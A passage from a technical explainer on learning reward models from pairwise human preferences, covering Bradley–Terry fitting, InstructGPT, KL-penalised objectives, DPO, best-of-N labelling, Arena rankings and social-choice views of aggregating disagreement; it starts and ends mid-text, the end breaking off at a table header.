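Minimising the sum of these losses is maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose an untrained network scores the chosen response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.2. The model's probability for the annotator's choice is then 33%, and the loss is 1.10. The slope of the loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with strength 0.67, which is the model's probability for the opposite choice. Once the chosen response leads by 1, the probability is 73%, the loss is 0.31 and the strength of the push is 0.27. This is the same as the Elo update, except that it changes a network's weights instead of two ratings.

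To build the network, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B). If developers train only the new layer, the task becomes logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. More often they train the whole network.

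The reward model scores all responses with one function, so training on a comparison of two answers about tax can change the score of an answer about gardening. This lets the model score responses that nobody has compared, but it also spreads mistakes. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, the model may give long answers high scores on every topic.

Scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, even though one function scores them all. Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding any quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A score of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 5 for an answer to another therefore doesn't show that the second is better. The annotators' choices don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which comes from the network's design and starting weights.

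*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that such scores provide no reliable threshold for accepting a response. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and the chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" can then tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. With 32 billion parameters, the model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks without these labels and 73.9% with them. Such benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly, so they are a poor test of an absolute scale.

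### Robots, games and InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its individual moments, so comparisons of clips trained a reward for every moment. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that a contractor couldn't compare.

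They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability of a choice can't fall below 5%, however large the difference in reward. A careless click on an option whose reward is 10 lower than the other's then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the fitted rewards much less.

Most comparisons took people three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the system from exploiting flaws in an early version of the reward.

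Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used comparisons to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. They ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass trained the network on the same text eight times. The researchers then used all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and reduced the computation, since the network processed each response only once. This method is a form of rank breaking, and a safe one because it weights every pair equally.

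The annotators agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other annotators 70% of the time. The best possible accuracy can be higher than the 73% agreement rate, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Always predicting the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time if every pair split annotators in the same proportion, but only 73% of the time if some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses.

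Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a smaller version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

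A reward model is reliable only for responses fairly similar to those in its training data. If developers simply maximise its score, the language model may drift towards odd responses that score well by mistake. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability under the model in training. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

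the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π.

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best model.

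Suppose the base model gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and B's reward is 1 higher. With β = 1, the optimal model gives B 40% of the time. This rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and 99.98% with β = 0.1. The formula is a Luce model in which a response's worth is π₀ exp(r/β). Adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt x multiplies all the worths for that prompt by the same factor, so the arbitrary level of each prompt's rewards doesn't affect the optimal model.

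Developers can't calculate Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible response. In standard RLHF, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm gradually makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* gives

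r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing π* with the language model in training, π, gives the loss

−log s(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))).

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the recorded triplets. The language model doesn't have to generate new responses during training, and its own probabilities serve as the reward model.

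Equivalently, each response has the worth v(y) = (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β. With β = 0.1, fitting a 75% preference means raising the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If each response has 100 words, training can achieve this by making each word of the chosen response about 6% more likely and each word of the rejected one about 5% less likely.

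The same substitution works for whole rankings. For three responses ranked y₁≻y₂≻y₃, Plackett–Luce gives

v(y₁)/(v(y₁) + v(y₂) + v(y₃)) × v(y₂)/(v(y₂) + v(y₃)),

and Z(x) cancels in each fraction. The loss is minus the logarithm of this product, and longer rankings just add more fractions. Training on a ranking of K responses as a single observation is called K-wise training. It uses the data more efficiently than splitting the ranking into pairs, but it assumes that annotators build their rankings from the top. If they discard the worst response first, as in the reversed model described earlier, training on all the pairs still recovers the right scores, while the K-wise loss uses the wrong ranking probabilities.

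Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this method can represent any set of preferences that a separate reward model can. However, its loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss still falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

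Raheja and Pochhi describe a related theoretical result about which responses the data must cover. A method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons needs data covering the responses of every model that training might produce. If the language model writes new responses during training, the data need to cover only the best model's responses.

Another difficulty is that annotators usually judge each pair only once, so every chosen response is unbeaten in the data. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, just as the likelihood keeps rising for an unbeaten option. Identity Preference Optimization, one of several variants that Raheja and Pochhi compare, replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance of the gap from 1, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches 1. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization uses responses labelled "good" or "bad" instead of pairs.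 SimPO drops the base model from the formula and uses the average log probability per word, so that length matters less.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can judge the responses in place of annotators, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is then 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and developers can use it in the same penalised objective. If the base model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the optimal model is right 65% of the time, as in the example above. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these rewards have a meaningful zero and mean the same thing for every prompt.

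DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was trained with both kinds of reward. Automatic checks scored its answers in mathematics and code, and reward models based on preferences scored its answers to general requests. Programs can't easily check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite, so developers still rely on comparisons for such qualities. These comparisons increasingly come from other language models instead of people.

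### What the comparisons recover

Bradley–Terry training produces scores whether or not the model is true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the triplets. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the share of triplets in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. The preference that the data contain is

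p(y, y′) = P(y, y′)/(P(y, y′) + P(y′, y)),

which is simply y's share of wins in its comparisons with y′. Bradley–Terry can represent these preferences exactly when every ratio P(y, y′)/P(y′, y) equals h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. This is the cycle condition in another form, with h as the worth.

One way to guarantee it is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently. Suppose the chosen response is A, B or C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rejected one with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. A then beats B in 50% × 30% = 15% of triplets and loses to B in 30% × 20% = 6%, so its odds of beating B are 2.5. In general, the worth of a response is its probability among the chosen responses divided by its probability among the rejected ones, which is 2.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C.

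Pukdee and colleagues suggest that developers look for violations of this independence as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be wrong. For example, the chosen and rejected responses are clearly dependent if someone creates each chosen response by editing the rejected one. But Bradley–Terry can still hold when the responses are dependent. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, the chosen response reveals the rejected one, yet Bradley–Terry fits both pairs perfectly. The proof shows only that some independent distribution has the same preferences, not that the actual data must be independent.

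When no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry probabilities, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each pair and weighting each pair by how often it appears. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. The 40/35/25 population from the first section, whose majorities form a cycle, shows how much this can matter. With unlimited data, the fitted order is:

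| Schedule | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | B, A, C |
| A–C a tenth as often as the others | A, B, C |
| A–B a tenth as often | B, C, A |
| B–C a tenth as often | C, A, B |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row, but any of the three options can come first.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that more data doesn't remove this kind of error. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 triplets, the estimated scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones.

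Even when the model is right, a limited dataset may not be enough to order responses correctly. It helps if the true scores are far apart and if the comparisons constrain the score function well on the pairs the model must rank later. Pukdee and colleagues call the second property connectivity. When each option has its own separate score, connectivity reduces to a measure of how well the network of comparisons links the options, but researchers can also calculate it for neural networks.

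They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the general-purpose prompts of UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average gap in score | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, which may explain why their comparisons were less useful for general prompts. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of gap and connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but did slightly better.

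### Differences that annotators overlook

A 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that annotators didn't notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference in reward by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair. The product gives the log odds of the annotators' choice. In this example, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C:

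| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

For example, C might be B with a glaring error added, while A is so different from both that it is hard to compare with either. The better response in each pair wins a majority of the comparisons. But if all three pairs are equally common, B's expected wins over one comparison of each pair are 1.28 and A's are 1.20, so Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. Adding annotators would make this wrong order more certain rather than correct it.

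If attention were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the scores. When it varies, the log odds usually fail the cycle condition, as they do here, so a careful analyst could detect the problem. A bias towards confident or well-formatted answers is harder to detect. It can shift each response's score by an amount that stays the same across comparisons, in which case Bradley–Terry fits perfectly but the scores mix quality with style.

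Xing also proved that the choices alone aren't enough to separate reward, attention and bias. Even if we know the attention factor, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which response is better when differences are small. Giving annotators more time or better tools may therefore help more than hiring more of them.

### Labels from the best of N

Developers often create triplets by having a language model write N responses to a prompt and asking a judge to pick the best. They pair the winner with either a random other response or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the resulting scores, assuming that the judge always identifies the best response.

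Under that assumption, the better response wins every comparison in which it appears, so no finite scores fit exactly. The analysis therefore begins with a simpler case, in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. In that case, a response's score is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is the response's probability of being the best of N divided by its probability under the language model.

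Suppose a language model writes A, B and C equally often, and A is better than B, which is better than C. The best of two samples is A with probability 5/9, B with probability 3/9 and C with probability 1/9. The score gaps are log(5/3) = 0.51 between A and B and log 3 = 1.10 between B and C. For the best of four samples, the probabilities are 65/81, 15/81 and 1/81, and the gaps grow to 1.47 and 2.71.

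The order is right in both cases, but the gaps depend on N and on how often the language model writes responses of intermediate quality, so they don't measure how much better one response is than another. The usual methods, which take the rejected response from the same N responses, approach similar results as N grows if the scores have a fixed limit.

A larger N makes the gaps wider, so small errors are less likely to reverse them. But it also makes nearly all the chosen responses excellent, which leaves few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In simulations with 131,072 triplets, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

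With real prompts and responses, a larger N improved accuracy when there were few triplets, but a smaller N never became more accurate as triplets were added. N = 16 with 2,048 triplets was as accurate as N = 2 with 8,192, but N = 16 required the language model to write twice as many responses. A reward model was the judge in this experiment, and people would probably make more mistakes when choosing among 16 long answers.

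### Recording how strong a preference is

A click shows which response an annotator prefers, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds the strength of the preference by ranking the comparisons themselves. It uses a signal such as response time to order a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then applies Plackett–Luce to that order. Each comparison's score is the difference in reward between its chosen and rejected responses, and a dummy item with a score of zero always comes last.

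For example, an annotator decides one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the differences in reward are currently 1.7 and 0.5, the probability of ranking the fast comparison first, the slow one second and the dummy last is

e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 42%.

Training raises this probability, which favours a larger difference for the faster choice. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Ranking each annotator's comparisons separately prevents a fast annotator's choices from all looking like strong preferences.

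In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset with four annotators per comparison, response times didn't help. Annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which may have hidden any link between time and preference strength. Asking them whether each preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

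Using agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising accuracy on that benchmark by 3 points. But the Bradley–Terry model in this test used no information about agreement. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the four votes separately would also give larger gaps to pairs on which annotators agree, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not report such a fit.

### Ranking whole models on Arena

Arena uses the same mathematics to compare language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each language model is an option with one score for all prompts, so the score depends on which prompts visitors enter.

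In December 2023, Arena switched from Elo updates to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Elo ratings depend on the order of the results, which makes sense for chess players whose strength changes, but not for a fixed version of a language model. Arena still reports scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%. In 2024 it added terms for length and formatting to the log odds, to separate their effects from the rest of an answer's appeal.

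Xing used 57,477 comparisons from Arena to test whether one score per model can describe such votes. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The cyclic part, which no scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008).

The departure from Bradley–Terry is therefore real but small. It could come from uneven attention or from combining different kinds of prompts and visitors. The votes also covered only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 remaining models, and the choice of pairs can affect the ranking when Bradley–Terry isn't exactly true.

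The best-known criticism of Arena's sampling is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). They reported that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and counted 27 that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their scores would on average be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Arena disputed some of the figures. A company whose models receive more votes gets more precise scores and learns more about the prompts visitors enter, which can help it train for the leaderboard.

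## What one reward does with disagreement

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when annotators want different things. Fitting it to their choices therefore turns many people's preferences into one decision, which is the subject of social choice theory. In effect, Bradley–Terry training applies a voting rule proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century. Under this rule, a candidate on ranked ballots gets one point each time a voter places a rival below them. A response's Borda score is its average probability of being chosen over another response from the same set.

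### Why Bradley–Terry ranks by Borda score

Suppose we know the probability p(y,z) that a random annotator prefers y to z, for all responses to a prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score r. Each comparison draws both responses independently from the same distribution, and a response that meets itself gets half a win. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use the win-matching condition from the section on estimating scores: at the best fit, each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. With s again the logistic function, this means that

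Borda score of y = the average over z of s(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function for every response because all responses are compared with the same mix of opponents. A response with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher reward. The uneven schedules in the previous section broke the same-mix condition because they compared some pairs less often than independent draws would.

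Shirali and colleagues proved a matching result for Direct Preference Optimization. With unlimited data, probability grows most, relative to the base model, for the responses with the highest Borda scores.

In the 40/35/25 population from the first section, with all pairs equally common, A's Borda score is the average of 65% and 40%, or 0.525. B scores 0.55 and C scores 0.425, so B came first in the earlier fits even though 65% of people prefer A to B. B's fitted score is 0.07 higher than A's, but training magnifies this gap when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak. At β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds of B against A by about 800.

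Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training. The learned reward then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each one wins. In this population each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward.

### Broad acceptability

The case for Borda is that it favours responses most people find acceptable. Only 25% of the population rank B last, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C. The usual objection is that bland responses, like the medium-length summaries in an earlier example, beat distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

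A second objection is that the winner depends on which responses the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues give this example with two equally large groups:

| Group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y beats X in 50.2% of their comparisons. X beats Z 57% of the time, and Y beats Z 52%. Suppose X and Y are equally common in the sample and Z makes up 2% of it. Y then gets the highest reward. If Z makes up 4% instead, X gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed and Y still has the higher average utility.

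Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers. The third of the four answers had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's favourite, and a modest change in how the answers were sampled put another one first. The respondents were describing their own plans rather than choosing an answer for everyone. The example tests the arithmetic on realistic figures but doesn't show a real reward model going wrong.

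### Near-duplicate responses

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a set of sampled responses usually contains near-duplicates. Pair comparisons were enough to keep duplicates from changing the winner in the earlier example with two kinds of response, but they are not enough with three kinds.

In the 40/35/25 example, changing only the number of paraphrases can put any of the three answers first. If we add a paraphrase of B, and everyone is indifferent between the two versions, A has two opponents that it beats 65% of the time. Its Borda score rises to 0.567, and it moves into first place ahead of the two versions of B, which score 0.533 each. If the set instead contains four versions of A and one each of B and C, C comes first with 0.53, because it beats A 60% of the time.

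Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define robustness to such duplicates as a kind of continuity. Adding a response close enough to an existing one should change the existing scores by an arbitrarily small amount, and the two responses should get nearly equal scores. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training, with a penalty on large scores, lacks this property.

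Their remedy weights each response by the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For instance, if the space is a unit square, three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9,1) gives it a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of the nearby response at (1,1) to 0.025, while the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with a paraphrase of B, the two versions of B would share a weight of one third, and B would rank first again.

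Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted loss is robust if people's scores change gradually across the space and the data contain the true win rate for every pair. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini generated, using the same model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard loss, but hardly changed the rewards under the weighted loss.

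This was a single prompt with simulated annotators, and the researchers don't claim that duplicates often cause such reversals. The method also needs a measure of distance between texts and a boundary for the space of possible responses. These choices affect the weights but don't come from the annotators. A strange response with no others nearby can get a large weight even if no user would want it.

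### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

If every annotator ranks one response above another, a reward model that can score each response independently will do so too. Anyone who prefers the worse response to a third must also prefer the better one to that third, so the better response has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward. Real reward models can't set each score independently, because one function has to score every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can reverse even a unanimous preference.

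They studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a response by a fixed weight and add up the results. Here is a small example of the problem, with four responses and two features:

| Response | Features | Two thirds of annotators | One third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| L | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| M | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

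The larger group values a response at its first feature plus twice its second, and the smaller group dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. Both groups prefer N to M. Yet when everyone compares every pair and always picks the response they value more, the best-fitting single reward has weights of about 0.33 and 0.21 on the two features and ranks M above N.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. The two groups disagree about every pair except M and N, so large weights would make the loss very high for one group or the other. Disagreement therefore limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, minimizing the loss fits the weights mainly to comparisons between responses with very different features, or to directions in which many comparisons point. M and N have very similar features, so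 their comparison has almost no influence.

Ge and colleagues proved that the failure can occur with any loss in a broad convex family that includes Bradley–Terry. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out an incorrect value in the proof, which can be corrected. A more practical reservation is that the proof, like the example above, relies on two nearly identical responses. It shows that training doesn't guarantee unanimity, but not that reward models make large mistakes on unanimous pairs.

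A more flexible reward function doesn't restore the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on their parameters. Their construction for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, so it uses 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

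One of several proposed remedies, from Ge and colleagues, fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most pairwise majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference. This works if a linear reward can represent every annotator's own ranking. It also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, which can't be determined from majority votes alone.

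Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They show that unanimity holds for linear rewards if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though the reward can still contradict majority preferences. Real datasets are far from this ideal, but the result suggests that choosing or reweighting pairs could help. Hollender and Kraiczy are concerned with systems in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Unanimity then means that one response is better on every principle, which is much more common than agreement among thousands of annotators.

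Nasipuri and colleagues allow a correction to each response's linear score, and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can use only the linear part to score new ones. The method therefore also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the resulting linear reward violated 16% fewer of these preferences than linear Bradley–Terry did.

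### How much average utility can training lose?

As explained earlier, anonymous comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) chooses x over y with probability s(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, given unlimited data and the population that makes this ratio largest.

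If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = η/(4s(η) − 2),

which approaches η/2 as η grows. For Borda, and so for standard reward training without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound of K². They also proved that its distortion is at least about η when η is large.

| η | Chance of choosing the better option when utilities differ by 1 | K | K² |
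|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, because a person who nearly always picks the better option gives no sign of how much better it is.

To see where K comes from, let η be 5. Suppose 2.5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no method can tell which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.025, about 2.5 times that of each of the others. With many responses, any method will almost always choose one of the others.

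Missing the best response lowers average utility by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If everyone's utilities were higher by 1, distortion would fall from 2.5 to about 1.015, although people's choices would be the same. A large distortion is therefore alarming only if zero has a real meaning, such as the utility of a response with no value.

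The penalty for leaving the base model can make the outcome much worse. Let η be 10, and suppose almost everyone values responses A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1, while the remaining 0.02% of people value only B. C wins nearly every comparison, but B beats it slightly more often than A does, at 0.0245% against 0.0223%. If 99.995% of the responses sampled for comparison are C, the learned reward is higher for B than for A. Suppose also that the base model almost never writes C, so a limited departure from it can only shift probability between A and B. Training then shifts probability towards B, whose average utility is about one five-hundredth of A's.

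The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η when the compared responses differ greatly from the base model's, and it has no upper limit if developers can choose which responses to pair. These cases are extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the base model. Their bounds also apply to Arena, where the top-ranked language model may not have the highest average utility for visitors.

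### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Instead of picking one winner, a method can pick a lottery, which gives each response a probability. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. To find it for the 40/35/25 population, write each majority as a margin, the winner's share minus the loser's. A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50, and C beats A by 0.20. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery breaks even against each of the three options if

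- against A: 0.20c − 0.30b = 0
- against B: 0.30a − 0.50c = 0
- against C: 0.50b − 0.20a = 0.

The solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's large margin over C raises A's probability. B, the Borda winner, has the lowest probability.

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues, applies this idea to language models by training them with a model of pairwise preferences instead of a reward. Two copies of the language model play a game in which each is trained to write the response that people would prefer. At the equilibrium, no other model would win more than half the time against the trained one. In practice, developers approach the equilibrium by training the model against its own earlier versions and penalizing both players for diverging from the base model.

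Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion never exceeds K, with or without the penalty, which makes it the best possible by this measure. The proof rests on two straight lines that bound the logistic curve. Let ℓ = (s(η) − 1/2)/η, and let U(x) be the average utility of x. For any two responses,

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ η(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)).

The same bound holds for the average over two lotteries. The Nash lottery wins at least half the time against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = K times that of the Nash lottery. The proof for Borda has to use such bounds twice, which gives the factor K².

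Maximal lotteries also ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however close the copies are. Maximal lotteries don't generally preserve minority views either. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, the lottery always gives the first. It randomizes only when no response beats every other by majority vote.

### Keeping the disagreement

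Another option is to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Suppose one response is worth 1 to everyone, while another is worth 4 to half the population and −2 to the other half. Both average 1, but the distributions also show the spread. A cautious developer could therefore train on the scores of the least satisfied tenth of people, which are 1 for the first response and −2 for the second.

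However, pair comparisons alone generally don't reveal the spread, so the result depends on assumptions about the noise or on extra questions, such as the anchor questions described earlier. Separate distributions for each response also don't show which people like which response. As the approval-voting example showed, two populations can rank each option first, second and last equally often and still have opposite majorities.

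Pairwise-calibrated rewards do record such links. In 2025, Daniel Halpern and others proposed fitting a small set of weighted reward functions so that the total weight of those scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the 40/35/25 population, three rewards with those weights, one for each ranking, match all the pairwise probabilities. A developer could show users the response that each reward scores highest, or pick one reward at random for each conversation.

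The drawback is having to train and use several rewards. A good match also doesn't prove that these rewards correspond to real groups of people, since quite different populations can have identical pairwise probabilities.

Personalised rewards go further and try to give each user what that user wants. If we knew everyone's ranking, the outcomes for this population would compare as follows:

| Method | A | B | C | Get their favourite | Get their last choice |
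|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| One calibrated reward at random | 40% | 35% | 25% | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Personalised rewards | 40% | 35% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

Randomising keeps all three answers in use, but here it gives more people their last choice than always answering B would. Only personalisation matches answers to each person's preferences, and it requires information about each person.

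Few users make enough comparisons to train their own reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that use mostly the same model for all users and estimate only a few numbers for each person, such as the weight given to each of several shared rewards. A handful of comparisons per user may then be enough, if people's tastes vary in only a few ways.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) personalises by group instead, using one comparison per user. The groups can overlap, so the same person might count as young, an expert and a parent. The algorithm keeps a lottery for each group and gives every user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. With enough data, the distortion bound K holds for every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of users needed grows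 only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups that included everyone together. Each person's ratings supplied one simulated comparison for training, and the researchers measured distortion on people they had held out. The figures are averages for the group with the highest distortion:

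| Method | Coffees | Answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
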